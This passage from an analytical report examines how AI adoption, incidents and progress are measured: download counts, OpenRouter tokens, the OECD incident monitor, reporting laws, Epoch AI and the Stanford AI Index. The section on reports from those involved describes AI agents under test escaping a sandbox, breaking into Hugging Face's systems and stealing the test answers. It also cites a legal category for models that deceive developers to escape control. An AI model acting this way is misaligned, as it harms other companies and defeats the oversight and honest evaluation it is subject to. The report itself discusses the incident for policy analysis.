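| Lambert and Brand, language models, total to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | 1.6 |

The dashboard figures come from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which reported them as the study's result. They cover a slightly different period from the paper's figures, but the treatment of repeat downloads probably explains more of the difference. In the raw counts, unaffiliated users and online groups have 21% of downloads instead of 58%. Software seems to download company models repeatedly, which inflates the shares of both countries. A minister could therefore cite the same research project for either "44%"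 or "17%".

Most downloads are for small models. In 2025, half of all downloads were for models with at most 406 million parameters, which are useful for searching or sorting documents but far from the frontier. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models of six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Automated tests tend to use small models because these download quickly.

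Among larger models, the leading country depends on the size class. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each class as of 23 May 2026. In the class above 250 billion parameters, Chinese models had about 79% of the top ten's downloads, mostly because of DeepSeek. In the class between 100 and 250 billion, they had 25%, while one American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had 48%.

Derivatives are better evidence of what developers choose to build on, since making one takes some work, but they are hard to count. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cited a figure of over 100,000 as evidence that Chinese AI was spreading worldwide. However, about half of the models on Hugging Face have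 fewer than 200 downloads each, so such counts may include many derivatives that almost nobody uses. Lambert and Brand leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads, as well as repackaged copies.

The newest figures show a much larger lead for Qwen. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Alibaba announced more than 3 billion, which eWeek describes as the total to date on all platforms and Fortune (2026) as the total for the past six months. eWeek's description fits better, because The Decoder had reported more than 750 million Qwen downloads over roughly the previous year, which brings the total on Hugging Face alone to about 2.8 billion.

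Part of the recent growth may come from AI coding agents rather than people. news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, notes that these agents have become a direct source of traffic on the site. It also reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the download count "a very noisy metric" but the best available. Since August 2026, the newsletter has also published a dashboard with daily figures by country and developer, announced in *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*. The dashboard makes trends easier to follow but does not make a download better evidence of use.

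### Two figures from CAISI

In September 2025, CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January, to almost eleven times the earlier total. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January, so the comparison starts when the company had few downloads.

Growth from a low starting point is a poor guide to which models are ahead. The same CAISI report found that Qwen's downloads had risen by 135%, according to a news story republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Lambert and Brand's data put Qwen at 325 million downloads at the end of August 2025. If that total was the result of 135% growth, Qwen had gained about 187 million downloads, more than the 128 million DeepSeek had accumulated in total by the start of 2026. Qwen had therefore probably added more downloads than DeepSeek, even though its percentage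 growth was lower. The news story also says that American companies still had the most downloads overall.

CAISI's download figure is good evidence that interest in DeepSeek's models rose sharply after R1. It does not show how many people used them, whether those people were American, or whether they had stopped using American models. CAISI's press release describes a rapid rise in "global use", which downloads alone cannot establish.

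In December 2025, CAISI reported that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. CAISI concluded that the model "has not had wide adoption". Comparing models at the same age is better than comparing total downloads, because older models have had more time to accumulate them.

The comparison still mixes models of very different sizes. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, which few organisations can run themselves, so most of its users probably reached it through Moonshot's own service or another host, which adds no downloads. To adjust for size, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. Kimi K2 Thinking had 385,000 downloads after 30 days, 1.77 times as many as that tenth-ranked model, so it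 was fairly popular for its size.

Their data also give gpt-oss-120b 2.7 million downloads at 30 days, which would put Kimi's downloads at 14% of that figure rather than under 5%. CAISI probably included the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which more people can run. If so, the percentage depends on whether one compares single models or whole families.

A slow first month is also a poor guide to later downloads. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.5, had 1.4 million downloads after 30 days and 10.4 million after 90. DeepSeek V3.2 had only 648,000 after 90 days but 16 million by 23 May 2026, when it was less than six months old. DeepSeek's increase could mean that many companies had started using the model or that a few automated systems had started fetching it constantly, and the download count can't be used to distinguish between the two.

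An official could cite CAISI's Kimi figure as evidence that few people were downloading the model to run it themselves, but not that few people were using it. Officials also can't follow adoption from one CAISI evaluation to the next, because CAISI gave no adoption figure when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

### Traffic through routing services

Token counts measure use more directly than download counts do, because a model processes tokens only when it receives a request. The best-known public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, though they had data only for the ten most used open models each month.

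Chinese models have kept their lead in token use. In August 2026, Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reported 34 trillion tokens in a week for Chinese models and 9 trillion for American ones. Two months later, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported weekly figures of 87 trillion and 19 trillion. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for nearly half of the later Chinese total.

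Chu's article, in the same Chinese state-run newspaper, wrongly presents these as figures for AI models "worldwide". OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through its own service. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or another developer's own app, companies that buy access directly from a developer or through a large cloud company, and anyone who runs a model on their own computers. These groups include most ordinary users and probably most large firms.

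The breakdown by country also looks incomplete. Chu gives a total of 172 trillion tokens, but the Chinese and American figures add up to only 106 trillion. Other countries' models are unlikely to account for the remaining 66 trillion. If all of those tokens belonged to American models outside the main rankings, the American total would be 85 trillion, and the Chinese lead would almost disappear.

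The two main studies of open models disagree about whether OpenRouter's traffic data is useful. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it because it covers a limited range of models and users and over-represents models that are hard to buy elsewhere. Lambert and Brand argue that all their measures show similar trends. That seems true for countries but not for individual companies. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27% of open-model traffic within about a month, with no matching rise in downloads. Meta's share of traffic fell from 37% to zero in 2025, while its Llama models remained the second most downloaded family.

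CAISI has also used OpenRouter, and found that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than an American open-weight model had received in its first month, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This is evidence about which open model OpenRouter's customers preferred, but not about how DeepSeek compared with closed models, which most of those customers could also have chosen.

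The mix of models used differs by platform. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, used open models for nearly a third of its AI requests in June 2026 and closed models for the rest, according to 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on a Chinese business news site. At around the same time, the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese developers.

Token counts also give cheap models a lot of weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $3.48 per million output tokens, and recent versions of Anthropic's Opus cost $25, about seven times as much. In Chu's figures, American models processed less than a quarter as many tokens as Chinese models, but if that price ratio held for all of them, the American models would have earned about 1.6 times as much. Customers may send routine work to a cheap model and difficult work to an expensive one, so neither tokens nor revenue alone measures how much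 a country depends on a model.

### Closed models: company reports, surveys and polls

Nobody can download a closed model, so estimates of its use have to rely on tokens, revenue or users. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that put closed models at 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, so even accurate download statistics would miss most of the market.

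Developers have the most detailed records, and their usage reports can describe what people ask for as well as how often they ask. But each company chooses what to publish and how to define an active user. A report on a chatbot may leave out people who reach the same model through another company's product.

Adding such reports together counts some people twice. Suppose three chatbots have 100 million, 60 million and 40 million weekly users. If half the users of each smaller service also use the largest one, and there is no other overlap, the three services have 150 million users in total rather than 200 million. Only a survey of individuals can measure this overlap, because no company knows what its users do elsewhere.

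Official business surveys ask a sample of firms whether they use AI. A well-drawn sample includes firms that have never tried it, which a company's own records do not. The answer still depends on whether one counts firms or workers. Imagine a country with 900 small firms of 10 workers each and 100 large firms of 500 workers each, where 10% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones use AI:

| Question | Share |
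|---|---|
| How many firms use AI? | 15% |
| How many workers are at a firm that uses AI? | 52% |
| How many workers use AI themselves, if a quarter do so at each firm that uses it? | 13% |

All three percentages describe the same economy. A survey that reached only the large firms would find 60%, which could easily be reported as "most companies now use AI". Wording also matters, because more firms will say yes to a question about any use in the past year than to one about use in producing goods or services in the past two weeks. The manager who fills in the form may also not know that staff use a chatbot on their own phones.

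Polls can pick up private use because respondents are asked directly. But asking "Have you ever used a chatbot?" will produce a much higher rate than asking "Did you use one yesterday?". People may also not realise that a search engine or a word processor has AI built in. Online polls can overstate use if the people who join them are more comfortable with technology than average. Before comparing two adoption rates, an official should check who answered, what period the question covered and what counted as use.

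Even a simple count of the large companies using a platform can be ambiguous. In March 2026, Hugging Face reported that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts on its site. A few months later, 龙 wrote that half of the Fortune 500 had deployed their own or open models there. The higher figure may reflect real growth, but the two do not form a trend because the first counts companies with accounts and the second counts companies that deployed models.

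Different measures can also move in opposite directions. 龙 cites a June 2026 report by UBS analysts, which found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending, mainly by restricting token use. If such limits work, a developer could report fewer tokens per customer while a business survey found as many firms using AI as before. The survey would be more useful to an official worried about dependence on a supplier, and the token count to one planning for data centres.

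## Incidents and hazards: counting harm from AI

Figures on use show how many people AI could affect, but not how many it has harmed. Governments count road deaths from police records and infectious diseases from doctors' reports, but the main counts of AI harm still come from newspapers. The OECD runs the largest of these, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and wrote the definitions that many officials use.

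### What counts as an incident

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the OECD's wording. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes elections
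- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial losses

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so near misses count as hazards. An incident is "serious" if it causes death or other grave harm. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

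Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a man stops taking his heart medicine on a chatbot's advice, falls ill and sues the developer. His illness is an incident if the advice contributed to it, because the definition includes indirect causes. The lawsuit is only evidence, and when he files it nobody has established what made him ill, so anyone classifying the news story has to decide whether to believe the claim. If a court later finds that he would have fallen ill anyway, the event was at most a hazard.

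Or suppose a researcher finds a flaw that would let strangers read a medical chatbot's conversations, and the developer fixes it before anyone exploits it. Nobody was harmed, so this is a hazard. But the definition doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be. A large company might fix hundreds of such flaws in a year, and a count based on news would include only the few that reporters heard about.

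Whether an event counts as an incident can also depend on the law. Perset and Aranda point out that a developer could cause harm before releasing anything, by training a model in breach of copyright. The same training run could therefore be an incident in one country but not in another.

### From news stories to a count

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor has worked since November 2024:

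1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". It passes on the events that it has tagged with AI concepts such as facial recognition, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
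3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an incident's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets. It writes a title and summary and fills in categories such as the type of harm, severity, country and people affected.
5. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

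The OECD gives two figures for the daily number of AI incidents and hazards, about 10 in one place and 30 in another. It does not independently verify the news stories behind these figures.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The monitor could therefore count the heart patient's case three times, when he sues, at the trial and at the verdict, unless the last step catches the repetition. Long court cases would then count more than injuries that the press covered once.

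Before November 2024, the monitor used a looser definition of an incident and different software. The OECD's *Event Registry data* shows that an incident could be an unexpected event with "deviations from expected performance", even if it harmed nobody. The old software looked for sentences that linked two named things, such as a carmaker and its driver-assistance system, and estimated whether each described an AI incident.

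In tests, 89% of the sentences that the program flagged described real incidents (its precision), and it found 90% of the real ones (its recall). The high precision partly reflects the test set, in which 72% of sentences described real incidents, a far higher share than in ordinary news. The figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 29% of the other sentences, which its developers had chosen to resemble incidents. If only ten of 100 similar sentences described real incidents, the program would flag nine of those ten and about 26 of the others, for a precision of 26%. Most news is easier to rule out than these test sentences, so precision in actual use was probably higher than that. The program did worse at labeling incidents, scoring only 57% for type of harm on a measure that combines precision and recall.

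Comparing counts from before and after November 2024 therefore mixes changes in the world with changes in the method. The looser definition would have raised the older counts, while the old software's mistakes could have moved them either way. The OECD is reclassifying its older entries with the new method, which should help. But if it reclassifies only the entries it already had, the data will still lack events that the old software missed.

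### What the rising count means

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes account for a growing share of the coverage, some for a shrinking share, and others for a share that rises and falls.

A shrinking share of reports does not mean that a problem is getting smaller. If total reports tripled while one theme fell from 20% to 10% of them, reports on that theme would still have risen by half.

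The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says that the available data show an "exponential increase" in incidents, though it concedes that the press probably covers only a small subset of them. Three things can raise the number of reports:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that the press reports

Suppose the incident count triples and the press reports the same share of harms as before. Harm per use would have fallen by 40% if use had grown fivefold, but risen by 50% if use had only doubled. The count alone cannot show which is closer to the truth.

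*AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, took a first step by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. The number of incidents was rising, but this rate was stable. That is good evidence that harm has not taken up a larger share of AI news, but weaker evidence about safety, because both numbers depend on press attention. For example, if use doubled and harm per use halved, the total amount of harm would stay the same. If the press also became twice as likely to report a given harm, the number of recorded incidents would double. If AI news as a whole doubled too, the rate would be stable even though harm per use had halved.

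A better denominator would measure exposure, as airline statistics do when they divide accidents by flights. For driverless cars it could be miles driven, for chatbots hours of conversation, and for hiring software the number of applicants screened. One denominator for all of AI would make little sense, because an hour of chat and an hour of driving carry different risks. Kinds of harm have also grown at different rates, according to TIME, so the total can hide one that is growing much faster than the rest.

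Even with the right denominator, analysts would need to know what share of harms the press reports. TIME describes work by the researcher Mylius, the AI Incident Database and others on borrowing methods from disease surveillance to interpret the noisy media data. Epidemiologists often estimate missing cases from the overlap between two lists. If newspapers report 100 injuries, hospitals record 60, and 30 are on both lists, the newspapers reported half of the hospital cases. If they also reported half of all injuries, the true total is about 200. This method works only if the lists are independent. Two trackers that both rely on newspapers would share more cases than independent lists would, so the estimate would be too low.

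### The AI Incident Database and harm to workers

The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, is the main alternative to the OECD's monitor. Anyone can submit a report, and people review each incident before adding it. In August 2024 it held 721 incidents, about as many as the OECD's monitor would collect in ten weeks at the lower of its two daily figures. Human review should reduce misclassification, but the number of entries depends on what people submit and how much time the reviewers have, so the database is better for studying individual cases than for measuring trends.

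*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined whether either of two AI incident trackers could inform policy on AI at work. A search of the OECD's monitor for American incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024 returned 600 results. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched all its entries for terms such as "hiring" and "worker death". Of the 126 incidents that matched, Ledford judged that 57 concerned AI's effects on workers.

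The 600 results from the OECD's monitor don't mean that it captured ten times as much harm as the other set. About 35% of them were "future threats", which Ledford excluded from the other set. The monitor's "workers" label also included employees of AI companies under pressure to build the systems. The results came from the old software, which scored 67% at identifying who had suffered harm.

Press attention also skewed the results towards some industries. Hollywood strikes over AI received heavy coverage, and incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where 70% of them were future threats. A labour ministry that allocated inspectors by these counts might send too many to film studios. Newspapers framed the same events differently, so whether an incident looked like a labour problem could depend on which article someone read. Ledford concluded that neither tracker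 was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers. That seems right for the counts, but individual entries could still give inspectors useful leads.

### Reports from those involved

Companies, users and victims know about events that newspapers never report. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting such events, so that countries can compare reports. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal on product recalls, and kept 29 for the form.

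Only seven of the 29 questions are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional. This makes it easy for a victim to report, but an undated report cannot be included in a monthly series, and a report that doesn't name the system cannot be used to show that a product keeps failing. Countries can make more questions mandatory, and a government that wants statistics probably should. The OECD plans to let people submit reports to its monitor in this format.

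The framework does not require anyone to report incidents, but some laws now do. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also submit reports through the office's portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

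According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and one of those three requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

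A breach in the summer of 2026 showed how narrow California's reporting requirement is. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment without internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. By the OECD's definition this was almost certainly an incident, since it harmed another company's property. But at a hearing in August, a California official said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The chair of the legislative committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

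Arnold and Llerena argue that such laws get the order wrong, because the duty to report depends on whether a model deceived its developer, and officials often cannot tell until they have investigated. The reports also need to contain little more than a date and a short description. This is a serious weakness in a law that, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains, aims to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy.

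The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under this rule but that future incidents may not be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Companies could therefore report too much or too little. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes an OpenAI report that the law may not have required. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

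So far, these duties have given the public very little data. OpenAI and the outside investigators it let in published the details of the Hugging Face breach, but the investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company responded. In Europe, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

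California keeps individual reports confidential, but from January 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year. Because the threshold is so high, the numbers will probably be small and hard to interpret. If the state received four reports one year and eight the next, a difference at least that large would occur about 39% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. A rise could also mean that companies were more willing to report. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators adopt them, the count will probably rise for that reason alone, so the state should also keep publishing a count under the old definition.

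## Epoch AI and the Stanford AI Index: who supplies the figures

If ten reports give the same figure because they all copied it from one estimate, their agreement is not confirmation. They count as one piece of evidence, and any mistake in the original figure is repeated in all ten.

Suppose ten groups separately estimate the compute of a training run, and each is typically wrong by a factor of 3. Averaging their answers on a logarithmic scale cuts the typical error to a factor of about 1.4 (3 to the power of 1/√10). Averaging ten copies of one estimate leaves it at 3. Real estimates usually fall somewhere in between, because the groups share some of their data. If the correlation between any two groups' errors is 0.5, ten estimates are worth fewer than two independent ones:

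10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

### One estimate in several reports

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the AI Index, also shows steep growth, but its charts of training compute all credit Epoch, so they cannot confirm Epoch's figures. The report says training compute "can be estimated independently", which is true in the sense that outsiders can estimate it without the developer's help.

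The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses published research and does not include its own measurements. Its statement that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 must therefore rest on other people's estimates, and the main public estimates for runs of that size are Epoch's. Expert reviewers may notice faulty reasoning, but like Epoch, they cannot check the result against the developers' records.

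Government publications also use Epoch AI's figures. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) lists a Federal Reserve note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* among the publications that mention its work. An official who finds similar compute figures in a central bank's note, the AI Index and the safety report should check whether they all come from Epoch before counting them as three sources.

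Margins of error can easily get lost when figures are copied. A planner who saw only Epoch's "5" for yearly growth would calculate 125-fold growth over three years, without knowing that Epoch's interval allows for anything from 64-fold to 216-fold.

Copied figures also go out of date, even on the supplier's own website, so a correctly cited figure may be wrong. A summary on Epoch AI's site describes Amazon's New Carlisle data centre as the largest known, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. By December 2026, Epoch's database listed the data centre at 818,000 and ranked it third.

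### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI began in 2021 and became an independent non-profit in early 2025. That year it raised $10.3 million, spent $5 million and had 21 full-time staff. It is small for the number of governments and companies that use its data.

It depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022, of which $47.8 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. A single grant in October 2026 was worth $22.7 million, more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. (The list leaves out donations under $70,000 and does not show what clients paid.)

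Luke Muehlhauser, Coefficient Giving's managing director for AI governance, told Epoch that the grant-maker also often used values from Epoch's reports in its forecasts of AI progress. None of this suggests that the donor influences the estimates. The more practical worry is that the data could stop if one organisation changed its priorities.

Epoch also does paid work for companies whose models it ranks. OpenAI commissioned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind paid for evaluations and for the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. xAI and Anthropic have also been clients. Epoch's public-sector clients include the EU AI Office and Britain's technology department, and it has consulted for AISI. Epoch does not publish its fees, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its income comes from AI companies.

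When choosing projects, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish and whether the work will be public. It sometimes accepts work that won't be public, such as advising governments on sensitive subjects. It does not lobby or recommend policies, though it may point out a policy's consequences. It invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. These holdings seem an unnecessary complication for an organisation that estimates chip sales and has investment firms as clients, even if they are part of a diversified portfolio.

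In 2025, Epoch AI's staff briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, congressional staff in Washington and the British government's AI directorate. Epoch's impact report quotes a Washington researcher who calls the organisation "highly trusted by all camps". Epoch chose which testimonials to print, so the praise is weak evidence. Rival AI companies, investors and regulators all pay for its work, which is stronger evidence because they would not all benefit from the same bias.

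### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath caused the most serious public dispute about Epoch's independence. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only around the time of that announcement, and some mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

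Critics objected that OpenAI had paid for the test, seen the questions and then announced its own score. Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that the contract had limited what Epoch could disclose. It also accepted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. The promise about training does not fully resolve the objection, because a developer that knows what kind of problem is on a test can direct its research towards such problems without training on the questions.

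Epoch now publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest, and has committed to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?*, from June 2025, stated that OpenAI was the only AI company with access to FrontierMath.

Epoch also withholds some problems from OpenAI. Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, has 50 problems, of which two are public and 20 are in a private holdout set. A much higher score on the problems OpenAI can see would be a warning sign, but 20 problems are enough to detect only a large advantage. Suppose a model solved 14 of the 28 other private problems and 6 of the 20 in the holdout set, or 50% against 30%. The standard error of that difference is about 14 percentage points, so the 20-point gap could easily be due to chance.

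### How Stanford compiles the AI Index

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford project. The first edition, in 2017, had about 60 pages. The ninth, in April 2026, has 423 pages, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises it. Its nine chapters cover subjects including research, the economy, medicine and public opinion.

A steering committee of 18 people guides the work. Most are academics, but the committee also includes people from Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and AI21 Labs, all of which develop AI models. Anthropic's member, Jack Clark, also co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring and co-chaired the OECD's expert group on compute. A fairly small group of people measures AI for governments, which is another reason not to treat their publications as entirely independent of one another.

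For each chapter, a small staff at Stanford works with outside contributors who supply data, analysis and advice. The data suppliers for 2026 include Epoch, LinkedIn, GitHub and the consultancy McKinsey. Much of what people cite as a Stanford figure therefore started somewhere else:

| Figure in the 2026 edition | Original source |
|---|---|
| 59 notable American models in 2025, and 35 Chinese ones | Epoch AI |
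| 362 AI incidents in 2025 | AI Incident Database |
| An average of 326 incidents and hazards a month | OECD |
| A fall in company transparency from 58 to 40 | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
| Openness scores mostly between 2 and 16 out of 100 | Artificial Analysis |

(The OECD average is about 11 a day, so of the two daily figures that the OECD gives for its monitor, 10 is much closer than 30.)

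The Index's own contribution is to choose the data, chart them over time and explain them. It also has a tool for comparing countries. Its co-chair Raymond Perrault credited economists with the research in the economics chapter, and the Index only with pointing readers to it. That is still useful, because few officials have time to read hundreds of papers.

Stanford HAI describes the AI Index report as independently sourced. The report is more independent than a company's own publications, but the wiki lists Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy among the Index's supporting partners. If that list is right, Epoch and the Index share a major funder. The Index has also paid Epoch for research, including a joint report on the cost of AI development.

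The AI Index takes its data on notable models from Epoch AI, so its figures reflect Epoch's choices about what to count. The 2026 edition reports that every major region released fewer notable models in 2025 than the year before. Epoch's researchers decide by hand which models are notable, and they keep adding older ones as they find them, so the most recent year may be the least complete. The Index warns that the dataset is not a census. The fall may still be real, but a government should not base an industrial policy on it.

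### Did transparency really fall from 58 to 40?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they disclose about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes the compute used in the final training run. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

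For the latest edition of the test, Wan and colleagues kept nine indicators, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some indicators became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it deliberately trained for. A company that disclosed the same information for the last two editions could therefore lose points.

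The set of companies had also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time, with an average score of 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, so their addition accounts for about half the fall.

Companies also cooperated less in 2025. In 2024, all 14 companies submitted reports about themselves, each publishing new information on about 17 indicators. In 2025 only seven did so, and the researchers searched public documents for information on the other six. A company that stopped cooperating could lose points even if its public documents stayed the same.

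Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell between 2024 and 2025:

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Submitted a report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | No |

Meta and Mistral account for 71% of the points these six companies lost. The small falls at Amazon, Anthropic and Google could easily come from the new indicators. But some companies did disclose less. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training compute and energy use, which it had disclosed a year earlier. A fairer test of the trend would compare scores on the nine unchanged indicators for the nine companies that appear in both editions.

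Each retelling of the fall in transparency scores made the trend sound a little more certain than the original research did. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentioned the index's new criteria when it announced the fall. Four months later, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, reported that companies "grew less transparent" and gave the same averages without mentioning the new criteria. A United Nations University page then described the score as falling after "improving for two straight years", though it had risen only once, because there had been only two earlier editions.

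The results for 2025 alone are much more reliable because they do not depend on a comparison with earlier indicators. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. The developers of the largest models disclosed the least about compute, so outsiders have the fewest ways to check Epoch's figures for the models that matter most to regulators.

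### What the Index's authors could not find

The AI Index reports that developers released 81 of the 102 notable models in its 2025 data without their training code. Stanford HAI also found that the standardised data needed to track progress in fairness, privacy and explainability do not exist. Almost all leading developers publish scores on capability tests, but few publish scores on tests of responsible behaviour.

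On 15 April 2026, in the week the report came out, several of its authors discussed such gaps at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), Brookings' transcript of the event, records that Perrault most wanted a count of the people in each country who can develop new AI technology. He thought this number mattered more than investment or publications, which mostly reflect it. The Index has partial figures for some countries but no uniform method.

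Public spending is hard to compare even where the amounts are known. Perrault explained that an American research grant mostly pays graduate students and perhaps a professor's summer salary, while European academics already receive a salary for all twelve months, so the same million dollars buys different things. There is little data on public spending in China, which weakens one of the report's most striking comparisons, that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Russell Wald, who runs Stanford HAI, said this was not a like-for-like comparison because it leaves out public money. The report also warns that Chinese government funds make the true gap smaller.

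Sharat Raghavan of LinkedIn described a similar problem with jobs. His company can see which workers list AI skills and which employers ask for them, but not whether AI makes those workers more productive. The tasks in a job affect one another, so knowing that AI can do one of them is not enough to tell whether it makes the worker more productive. Perrault added that some companies blame AI for layoffs that may instead result from overhiring during the pandemic.

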